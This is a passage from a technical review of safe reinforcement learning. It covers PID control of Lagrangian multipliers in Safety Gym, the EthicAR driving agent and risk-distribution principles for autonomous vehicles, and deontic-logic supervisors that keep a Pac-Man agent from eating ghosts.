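The derivative term contributes nothing while costs fall. Suppose the cost climbs from 5 to 15 to 23, still under the limit of 25, and all three gains are 0.01. At 23, the integral is zero and the proportional term is −0.02, but the last rise of 8 adds 0.08, so the weight is 0.06 before any violation. However, Stooke and colleagues show that the derivative term weakens both the existing friction and the force that returns the cost to its limit, and they warn that it may be prone to instability. Differences between noisy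 cost estimates are also noisier than the estimates themselves, so in the experiments they smoothed the term and compared each policy's cost with that of the policy 15 rounds earlier.

A large penalty weight λ would cause very large policy updates, so Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ. Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 9, for example, reward gets 10 per cent of the weight and cost gets 90 per cent.

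The other adjustment corrects for the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but the multiplier must then be 10 times as large, and all the gains must change too. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. On a simple navigation task, this made the training curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

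### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect constraints while learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe its design in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simple point robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The 18 tasks with constraints contain things to avoid, including marked danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Each time step with any unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1.

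Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5 per cent of steps. They compared CPO with plain multipliers added to two standard training algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO without a limit, were:

| Method | Reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost over all of training |
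|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods came close to meeting the limit and CPO did not, which contradicts the results in the original CPO paper. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and suspect that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the learned prediction of danger that had removed almost all of CPO's excess over the limit in 2017, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO. On the Doggo tasks, however, PPO with a multiplier stayed within the limit but achieved essentially nothing, earning a relative reward of 0.0.

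Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and used different limits. Their clearest example is DoggoButton1, in which the four-legged robot presses a series of buttons while avoiding danger zones, gremlins and the wrong buttons. With a limit of 200, which allows unsafe contact on a fifth of all steps, the plain multiplier and the cost oscillated throughout training. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. Proportional-integral control also damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100 and 150.

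Raising the integral gain stopped the cost oscillations in DoggoButton1, but the weight then jumped between its extremes and the robot earned less reward. Proportional control kept the weight steadier, so the robot could keep learning its task in every round. On four tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control lowered the total excess cost over training for every integral gain below 0.1, so the choice of that gain matters less. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in DoggoButton1. In a navigation task where the limit rose from 10 to 35 partway through training, it made the cost climb more gradually.

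These experiments compare PID control only with the plain multiplier. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which documents the successor to Safety Gym, put it beside CPO as well, with a limit of 25. On three tasks with a four-legged ant, the final costs were:

| Task | PPO with multiplier | PPO with PID | TRPO with multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntButton1 | 21.60 | 17.45 | 48.70 | 100.30 |
| AntButton2 | 14.85 | 28.70 | 49.45 | 35.60 |
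| AntCircle1 | 63.90 | 47.50 | 26.30 | 26.80 |

PID control had a lower cost than CPO on the two button tasks but a higher cost on the circle task, and it met the limit only once.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured violations during training, again with a limit of 25. On RacecarGoal, a navigation task, PPO had a violation rate of 81 per cent with the plain multiplier and 72 per cent with PID. Their controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), reduced the rate to 47 per cent. It estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier and corrects for them. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly towards 25, so by design it allows some violations early on.

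The main practical complaint about PID is that it needs tuning. *CSPO* notes that it has more parameters to set than an ordinary multiplier, and Zhang and colleagues argue that gains which suit one task rarely suit another. ADRC is supposed to need less tuning, but its violation rate on RacecarGoal ranged from 20 to 70 per cent as one gain went from 0.01 to 1. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the effectiveness of Lagrangian methods depends crucially on the multiplier. Researchers are still proposing replacements, including a rule by Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), who report in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it kept the mean cost within budget in all six of their settings.

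### Which cost the controller regulates

The controller regulates the average cost per episode of the policy currently in training. Stooke and colleagues estimated that average from batches of about 13,000 simulated steps, or 13 episodes' worth. They then smoothed the proportional signal so heavily that it would take about 14 rounds to reflect half of a sudden change. A single bad episode therefore has little effect on the weight. As with any limit on expected cost, low-cost episodes can also offset high-cost ones.

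Averaging over successive policies can also hide violations. If the limit is 25 and policies alternate between costs of 5 and 45, their average equals the limit. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, in which costs below the limit cancel those above it, from hard violation, which counts only the excesses. In this example, each pair of policies adds nothing to the soft violation but 20 to the hard violation. Ray and colleagues measured safety during training by the average cost per step, and they acknowledge that a wildly oscillating run can score the same as a steady one. Stooke and colleagues summed only the excesses, so their measure reflects the oscillation.

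The controller stops when training ends. The multiplier has shaped the policy but doesn't help choose the finished agent's actions, and if the agent meets more hazards than it did in training, the penalty weight doesn't increase. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusts a multiplier from episode to episode after deployment. In four of its five environments, the multiplier peaked within the first three episodes and then slowly declined. Even this kind of controller can respond to harm only after it has happened.

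### Proofs of stability

Stooke and colleagues derived their friction term for an idealised learner that follows exact gradients in continuous time, and they left a rigorous analysis to others. Earlier convergence proofs had required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and PID control is meant to correct that slowness.

The most relevant proof since then is in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025). It shows that proportional–integral control converges to the same solutions as the augmented Lagrangian method, a classical technique that combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Near a solution, a large enough proportional gain removes the oscillations, but too large a gain can slow convergence.

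Their theorem does not require the reward or cost to have a simple shape, so in principle it can apply to a neural network. But it covers only training that starts close to a solution, and that solution must be strictly better than its permitted neighbours. Large networks often fail the second condition because many neighbouring parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and a single policy step for each change in the multiplier λ, whereas Stooke and colleagues took several steps. The number of steps matters because if training ran to completion before each change in λ, the bridge robot would go back to all-or-nothing crossing, whatever the controller did.

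Zhang and colleagues prove that ADRC keeps the cost near its target in a simplified model of training, and they expressly do not claim safety in individual episodes or global convergence for neural policies. Their link between the model and real training is also very loose. It allows the average cost to change in one update by as much as

2B√(2δ) / (1 − γ),

where B is the largest possible discounted cost and δ limits the size of the policy change. With their δ of 0.02, a γ of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, B is 100 and the permitted change is 4,000. As with CPO's bound, the discount factor is largely to blame.

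Other recent proofs concern multipliers without proportional or derivative terms. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves that an integral update makes a learned drone policy satisfy its constraints, again provided that the multiplier changes slowly relative to the policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees for multiplier methods apply only to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training.

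Lu and colleagues prove convergence for the final policy instead. Their method rewards some randomness in the policy and continually shrinks the multiplier a little, which also damps the oscillations. The proof covers policies stored as tables and log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on computation by about 11. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers guarantees for more general policies, but Lu and colleagues consider the assumptions behind such results too restrictive, and one common assumption fails even for log-linear policies. None of these proofs covers a neural policy trained from scratch with a PID controller.

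## A self-driving car with a limit on the risk it imposes on others

In the robot experiments, the cost represented harm only loosely, since a simulated ant leaving a strip of floor injures nobody. A cost for a car can represent harm more closely, because crash records show how often collisions at a given speed cause serious injury. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car called EthicAR under a limit on such a cost. They adapted the cost from the planner in Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp's *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). That planner compares possible paths using a formula its designers wrote, whereas EthicAR learns a policy.

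### From a planned path to a cost

EthicAR's policy receives the positions and relative speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, along with the car's own motion and the road ahead. Li and Okhrin assume that this information is accurate. The policy then chooses a target sideways position, a target speed, and a time of up to two seconds to reach them. A path planner fits a smooth curve to these targets. A PID controller, the same type of controller that adjusted the penalty weight in the last section, regulates the car's speed, and a second controller steers the car back towards the curve when it drifts.

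The program calculates the cost of a planned path from the expected positions of other road users. A neural network forecasts each nearby vehicle's most likely position, with a bell-shaped spread around it. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin used the path each person actually took in the recorded data, with random noise added, instead of a network's forecast.

The program then draws a rectangle around the car and around each forecast position. If the rectangles never overlap, it sets the collision probability to zero. If they overlap, the probability is

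P = exp(−D²/2),

where D is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of the forecast.

This is quick to compute but rough. A path that clears a cyclist's expected position by ten centimetres gets a collision probability of zero, however uncertain the forecast. The formula can also give far too low a probability when a collision is likely. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 metres long, are in line, and the forecast puts their centres 4 metres apart with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The chance that they overlap is about 69 per cent, but D is 4, so P is 0.03 per cent. The program uses the highest risk along the path, which reduces this error if the path continues further into the other car.

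The harm estimate starts from the change in speed that a collision would cause. For road user A in a collision with B, it is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (relative speed),

where m is mass. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The harm is then

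H = 1 / (1 + exp(4.457 − 0.177 Δv − c)),

where c is a small adjustment for the side of the impact. Without it, H is 0.058 for the cyclist and 0.013 for the driver. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted curves of this form to US crash records, so H approximates the probability of a serious injury. They fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Okhrin list a single pair of main coefficients, so in EthicAR a cyclist's lack of protection seems to count only through the difference in mass.

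The risk to each person is P × H. EthicAR's cost adds three terms with equal weights of 3.33:

- the mean risk over all road users;
- the mean difference in risk between pairs of road users, which penalises unequal treatment;
- the largest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1, whatever its probability.

Because the first two terms are averages, endangering one pedestrian uses up less of the limit on them when more people who are not at risk are nearby. Suppose a path puts a risk of 0.01 on one pedestrian. If one other person is nearby and at no risk, the mean risk is 0.005 and the mean difference is 0.01. If nine others are nearby and at no risk, both figures fall to a fifth of those values, 0.001 and 0.002, although the pedestrian is in the same danger.

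### Training on rare dangers

EthicAR learns by a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate future reward and cost. Li and Okhrin gave the networks a memory of recent observations, because a single observation does not show what a driver has been doing. They trained separate agents with limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0 on the expected discounted cost. Such a limit could give at most an expectation guarantee, and they do not prove that training achieves it.

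The car is rewarded for making progress and keeping to a desired speed, and penalised for jerky motion, leaving the road and collisions. The penalty is 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Li and Okhrin point out that EthicAR behaved considerately towards cyclists although its cost gives them no special priority, but the larger penalty for hitting them may have contributed.

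In ordinary traffic the cost is nearly always near zero, so an agent replaying memories at random would rarely see a dangerous one. Li and Okhrin therefore give priority to memories whose reward and cost the critics predicted badly. The larger of the two errors gets more weight in setting the priority. If the error about cost is four times the error about reward, it gets 80 per cent of the weight. A correction during learning offsets most of the bias from replaying unusual events more often.

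### Results on recorded traffic

Li and Okhrin trained the agents in a simulator called MetaDrive on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings from six US cities. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of driving. They then tested each agent on 75 scenarios that were not in the training data.

EthicAR was compared with versions that lacked the prioritised replay or the memory, and with a version that had no limit and instead subtracted the cost from the reward as a fixed penalty. The comparison also included a "selfish" EthicAR, which limited only the risk to itself, and a standard agent that had only the ordinary reward.

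| Agent | Risk to others, limit 1.0 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 0.6 | Risk to the car, limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish EthicAR | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Without prioritised replay | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Without memory | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Fixed penalty (no limit) | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Standard (no limit) | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.082 |

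With the full system, a tighter limit meant less risk to others. Without prioritised replay, the risk rose as the limit tightened, which suggests that the agent was not learning much from the cost. The training curves for a limit of 1.0 support this reading, since all the agents earned similar rewards but only EthicAR settled within the limit. Individual results vary widely, with a spread of 0.074 around EthicAR's best mean of 0.071. The fixed penalty is also a weak comparison, because Li and Okhrin report results for only one weighting, and another might have performed better.

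EthicAR was safer for its own passengers than the selfish version at two of the three limits. Li and Okhrin take this as evidence that cooperative driving also benefits the car. A simpler explanation is that the same limit restrained the selfish version less, because the risk to the car is usually much smaller than the risk to others.

In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with congestion in the opposite lane. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, while the standard agent and the versions without replay or memory tried to overtake. In another, a car turned right into EthicAR's path. EthicAR had the right of way but yielded, while the standard agent and the version without prioritised replay crashed. Every agent kept its acceleration within comfortable levels.

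Li and Okhrin do not report how many of the 75 trips ended in a collision, or whether the accumulated cost on those trips stayed within the limit. The abstract of a November 2025 revision, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, reports 25 to 45 per cent fewer conflicts across two benchmarks. *Learning to Drive Ethically* reports tests only on the Waymo scenarios and gives no such figure.

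### Pedestrians whose future the program already knew

The recorded paths matter most for pedestrians and cyclists, the people the system is meant to protect. The cost used to train EthicAR's policy and the risk scores in the table both depend on knowing what each of them went on to do, although the policy itself never receives those paths.

Suppose a child stands at the kerb throughout a recording. The car can pass close by at speed with almost no cost, because the "forecast" already places the child on the pavement. A real forecast would allow some chance that the child steps out. In principle, training on enough recordings of children who stay and children who step out would make up for this, because the policy cannot tell them apart in advance and would learn to be careful near all of them. However, 1,300 scenarios are unlikely to contain many children stepping into traffic.

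The comparison between agents is still informative, since all of them had the same advantage. The absolute level of risk to pedestrians and cyclists is much less certain, and a car on a real road could not calculate it this way. Li and Okhrin leave predicting pedestrians' and cyclists' movements to future work. Until they add it, the results are better evidence of how EthicAR deals with other vehicles than of how it would treat pedestrians.

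### Five principles for distributing risk

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk each path poses to each road user. It discards paths that are physically impossible, lead to a collision or exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It then follows the remaining path with the best combined score for risk, travel time and comfort, and repeats the process at the next time step.

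Three of its principles are the ones EthicAR borrowed: low total risk, equal treatment and protection of the worst-off. A fourth, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk to a person who creates the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weight never falls to zero, so the risk to a pedestrian who runs into the road still counts in the planner's choices. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing mortal danger. They did not test this principle, because the other road users in their simulations followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

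The fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. If at least one path stays below this limit, the planner must choose among the paths that do. If none does, the planner drops the limit, ignores comfort and travel time, and chooses the path with the lowest risk cost. The limit applies to each path separately, whereas EthicAR limits the risk over a whole trip, averaged across trips.

The planner needs several principles because each one, used alone, can recommend something most people would reject. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives examples with two people. Under equal treatment alone, the planner would choose certain, maximal harm to both over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one. Under protection of the worst-off alone, it would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50 per cent chance of harm of 1.0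 for each person, although the certain harms have the higher expected total. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, treated such conflicts as an objection. They argued, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. A weighted sum settles every conflict according to weights that someone has chosen.

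Geisslinger took the weights from a survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. He then ran different versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous, and added up the harm from all collisions.

| Version | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to others | Of which pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
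| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The selfish planner and the one with survey weights caused almost the same total harm, but the selfish one caused more than twice as much to pedestrians and cyclists. The version that considered only the worst-off did badly even for them. It ignores probability, so it can steer into a likely collision to avoid a remote chance of grave harm.

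### One cyclist or four people

Suppose a car must choose between two plans. Plan A puts a risk of 0.010 on one cyclist and none on three other people nearby. Plan B puts a risk of 0.003 on each of the four. The totals are

A: 1 × 0.010 = 0.010  and  B: 4 × 0.003 = 0.012.

Minimising total risk means choosing A, but a cap of 0.005 per person rules out A and allows B. If risk means the probability of a serious injury, the cap leads to about two more serious injuries for every 1,000 such choices, but nobody bears a risk above 0.005.

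The equality term also favours B. The mean difference between pairs is 0.005 under A and zero under B, which outweighs A's slightly lower mean risk (0.0025 against 0.003) when the two terms have equal weight. The worst-off term could favour either plan, because it depends only on the size of the harm. If the people in plan B each face a 1 per cent chance of harm of 0.3, this term favours A when the cyclist faces a 10 per cent chance of harm of 0.1, and B when the cyclist faces a 2 per cent chance of harm of 0.5, even though the cyclist's risk is 0.010 in both cases.

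A cap alone also lets small risks to many people add up, as in Smith's case of the polluted river. Plan C puts a risk of 0.004 on each of 20 people, so it passes the cap even though its total risk is 0.080. Geisslinger and colleagues' order of steps handles this case well if the planner minimises total risk after applying the cap. The cap removes A, and B has a lower total risk than C. But someone who thinks fairness does not justify two extra injuries will still prefer A, and measuring risk cannot settle that disagreement.

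### Whose view of the risk

Even "the risk to the cyclist" can depend on whose uncertainty the planner counts. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its planner has no uncertainty about the car's own next move and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has no idea that it is coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners, including Geisslinger's, use only the car's uncertainty about other people, not their uncertainty about the car. They also say that his planner leaves out differences in how badly each side would be hurt. The second criticism seems wrong, since the harm formula gives a light cyclist a much larger change in speed than a heavy car.

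Their own planner can minimise risk from the car's perspective (egoistic), from other road users' perspectives (altruistic) or from both equally (collective). It trades risk off against staying on course and at the desired speed, with no limit on the risk. They ran it in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded highway traffic. For the altruistic and collective versions, they repeated each scenario with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements.

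The collective version raised the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic version, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version put the car at considerable risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective version did. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

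The method still relies on the car's estimate of the other drivers' perspective. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand, gave every other driver in a scenario the same level, and used simulated traffic that did not react to the car. They also compared planners on overall risk using the quantity that the collective planner minimises, which favours that planner. The trade-off between the car's risk and other people's is more informative than that comparison, but its size depends on the uncertainty levels they chose.

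### The designers' reply

Choosing what to limit is therefore an ethical decision. The designers do not deny this, but they reply that every planner involves such a decision, usually without anyone noticing. The IEAI, the Munich institute for AI ethics that funded Geisslinger and colleagues' work, points out that the distance a car keeps also determines who bears more risk. Geisslinger and colleagues add that speed limits already trade safety against the flow of traffic. An explicit threshold lets the public debate that trade-off, and Geisslinger and colleagues want the numbers to come from a social consensus among road users.

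The reply is strongest for numbers that people outside the field can interpret. A cyclist could object to a cap of 0.005 on each person's probability of serious injury. EthicAR's limit of 0.6 is just as explicit, but it applies to a discounted sum of mean risk, inequality and worst possible harm, which does not translate into a number of injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues' cap would be easier to debate, but they have not proposed a value for it.

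## A game-playing agent bound by written norms

Most written rules are not quantities, unlike the risk that a car imposes. For example, a traffic code may forbid drivers to pass a red light but permit a right turn on red when it is safe. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, can represent such rules directly. Since 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien have used it to control learned agents, mostly in an "ethical" version of the arcade game Pac-Man.

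Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and eats food pellets for 10 points each. Eating all 97 wins the game and earns another 500 points. He loses a point with each move, and two ghosts wander at random and kill him if they touch him. When he eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" rule forbids him to eat ghosts. This rule is a useful test because breaking it raises the highest possible score from 1,370 to 2,170.

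### From a game position to a list of forbidden moves

In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced a program that checks the moves of an agent that has already finished training. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is at column 2, row 5. The supervisor reasons as follows:

1. It records the position as facts: where Pac-Man is, where the ghost is, and that the ghost is scared.
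2. A "counts-as" rule links these facts to a more abstract concept. Moving north would take Pac-Man to row 4, one cell from the ghost, so the ghost counts as within range to the north.
3. The norm says that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
4. Another rule says that if a scared ghost is within range to the north and eating it is forbidden, then moving north is forbidden.

The supervisor forbids any move that could end in eating the ghost, even though the ghost might move away. A theorem prover called SPINdle takes about a millisecond to derive which moves are forbidden. It uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a higher-priority rule defeats it. The agent then chooses the permitted move with the highest predicted score. Since the norms are separate from the policy, a designer can change them without retraining the agent.

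Sometimes every move breaks a norm. The supervisor then supposes, for each move in turn, that the agent is obliged to make it, and computes

score = (rules applied) − (rules defeated).

It passes the moves with the highest score to the agent, whose policy breaks any tie. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between the commands of the Vedas. This "lesser evil" method counts rules without weighting them by seriousness, so one grave wrong can score better than two trivial ones. Writing one prohibition as two rules also doubles its weight.

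### What the filter achieved

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested the supervisor in batches of 1,000 games with an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
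| "Vegetarian" (only blue ghosts protected) | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| Vegan, power pellets off limits | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, whole regions around them off limits | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The agent won almost as many games with the vegan rule as without it, and most of the drop in its score came from lost ghost points. The supervised agent ate no ghosts in an earlier test of 100 games but ate 43 in the larger test, so a short test can't establish much about how well the agent follows the rule.

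Nearly all of the vegan agent's recorded violations happened when two scared ghosts closed in from both sides. Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man has no compliant move only in this situation and when a single ghost traps him in a dead end. He can also eat a ghost by accident if he and the ghost reach a power pellet at the same time, because the ghost becomes scared only after he has committed to the move.

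The supervisor's main procedure provably returns either compliant moves or nothing. This guarantee covers only the next move, so the supervisor can let Pac-Man walk into a corridor where he will have to eat a ghost two moves later.

Forbidding the agent to eat power pellets prevented the problem, since the ghosts then never became scared, but the agent lost most of its games. It had learned its policy without the restriction, so the policy kept selecting moves that the supervisor blocked. When the second-best move was to stand still, Pac-Man did so, sometimes until a ghost killed him.

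### Shields that look ahead

Shielding, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), deals with such traps in advance. The designer writes a specification, such as "Pac-Man is never in the same cell as a scared ghost", in linear temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Before the agent starts, an algorithm uses the specification and a simplified model of the environment to find the states that can still lead to an unavoidable violation. The resulting shield blocks actions that lead to those states, much as a control barrier function keeps a physical system inside its safe set.

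A shield can therefore give a guarantee for a whole game if its model is right. The supervisor needs no model of the ghosts' behavior, but it cannot detect a trap in advance. A strict shield might have to be very cautious in this game because it would have to allow for every path the randomly moving ghosts could take.

According to Neufeld and colleagues, the supervisor also differs from a shield because it can adopt new norms during operation, whereas a shield is fixed before the agent starts. They also argue that linear temporal logic, unlike defeasible deontic logic, cannot properly express a duty that arises when another duty is violated.

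### Punishing violations during training

An agent that learns the norms can take them into account when it plans. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car whose route crosses private land. A runtime filter stops the car at the boundary and makes it turn back, whereas a car that had learned the rule would take another road from the start.

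Neufeld therefore used the supervisor to judge the agent's actions during training. Whenever the theorem prover derives that an action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty of −1, which the algorithm records separately from the game score. For each action, the agent learns to predict the future score (Q_x) and the future penalties (Q_N). Neufeld combined these predictions in two ways.

The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum, Q_x + wQ_N. If some policy minimizes violations from every state, then with a large enough weight w, the best policy keeps violations to that minimum and earns the highest score possible while doing so. A fixed weight failed in the bridge example, where the target lay between two extremes, but it works here because the target is itself an extreme.

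In thresholded lexicographic learning, the agent ranks actions by min(Q_N, C), where C is a threshold, and uses the score only to break ties. Suppose one move has no expected violations (Q_N = 0) and a predicted score of 400, and another has 0.3 expected violations (Q_N = −0.3) and a predicted score of 600. With C = 0, the first move wins, however large the difference in score. With C = −0.5, both moves count as −0.5, so they tie and the second wins on score. A negative threshold therefore works like a positive limit on future violations, applied at every choice. Neufeld set C to 0, so no amount of score can justify a violation, as with a side constraint.

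She tested both methods in a miniature game with one ghost on a grid of 5 by 3 cells. They learned the same policy, so their results were identical over 1,000 games:

| Training | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Score only | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and norms | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Score and norms | On | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

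Neither technique was enough alone. The filter nearly eliminated violations but ruined the play of an agent trained without the norms. Training preserved the agent's play but left 142 violations, nearly all of them avoidable, since the supervised agents avoided them. The theorems guarantee the fewest possible violations only for an exactly optimal policy, which 9,000 training games did not produce.

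The full maze has too many positions to store a value for each, so Neufeld estimated the values from a few features, such as the number of nearby ghosts. Thresholded learning then failed completely, with Pac-Man staying at his starting point, where he could not break any norm. This is probably because estimated values rarely tie exactly, so the score rarely affects the choice of action.

The weighted sum still worked: the agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. It ate 43 with the filter alone and 21 with both methods together. Chance could easily explain the difference between 34 and 43, but it is a less likely explanation for the difference between 43 and 21.

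Training also makes norms harder to change. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the agent in the full maze ignored it even after training, because its features did not distinguish the ghosts by colour. It learned the permission only after she added that distinction by hand.

### The white fence

Ordinary limits struggle with exceptions and with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty. Logicians test their systems on puzzles of this kind, known as deontic paradoxes. One of them, which Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) discuss in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, concerns the rules for a holiday cottage:

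- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Standard deontic logic cannot represent these rules consistently. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the first rule. The third rule is an exception that cancels both duties, so a fence by the sea may be any colour.

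A designer could still assign each outcome a cost equal to the number of broken rules:

| | No fence | White fence | Green fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| By the sea | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No limit on this cost expresses the rules for inland cottages. Under a limit of 0, both fences are violations, and an owner who already has one gets no guidance. Under a limit of 1, the white fence complies fully, so "no fence, but if there is one, make it white" becomes "a fence is fine if it is white". Hatschka and colleagues warn against this confusion, because a white fence improves the situation but remains undesirable.

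Minimising the cost does give the right order, with no fence best, then a white fence, then a green one. The objection therefore applies to using a single limit, but not to using numbers. Filling in the table is harder. With 20 yes-or-no conditions it would have over a million rows, and adding one exception could change thousands of them. With a logic, the designer can write a few sentences and have a theorem prover work out the table.

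Also, a zero in the table can mean either that a rule explicitly permits an act or that no rule forbids it. If someone later adds a general ban on structures near the beach, only an explicit permission could override that ban.

Neufeld's training method failed the fence test. Every forbidden action received the same penalty, so an agent would have had no reason to prefer the white fence to the green one, a limitation she acknowledged. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) proposes counting the violations for each action instead, which would reproduce the costs of 1 and 2. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports case studies in which penalties for violations captured exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

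The runtime supervisor can already handle such duties. In a position where Pac-Man could not avoid the risk of eating a ghost, Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if he eats one, he must be standing still. Moving east or west now broke two norms, so the supervisor recommended only that he stop. They demonstrated this on a single recorded position.

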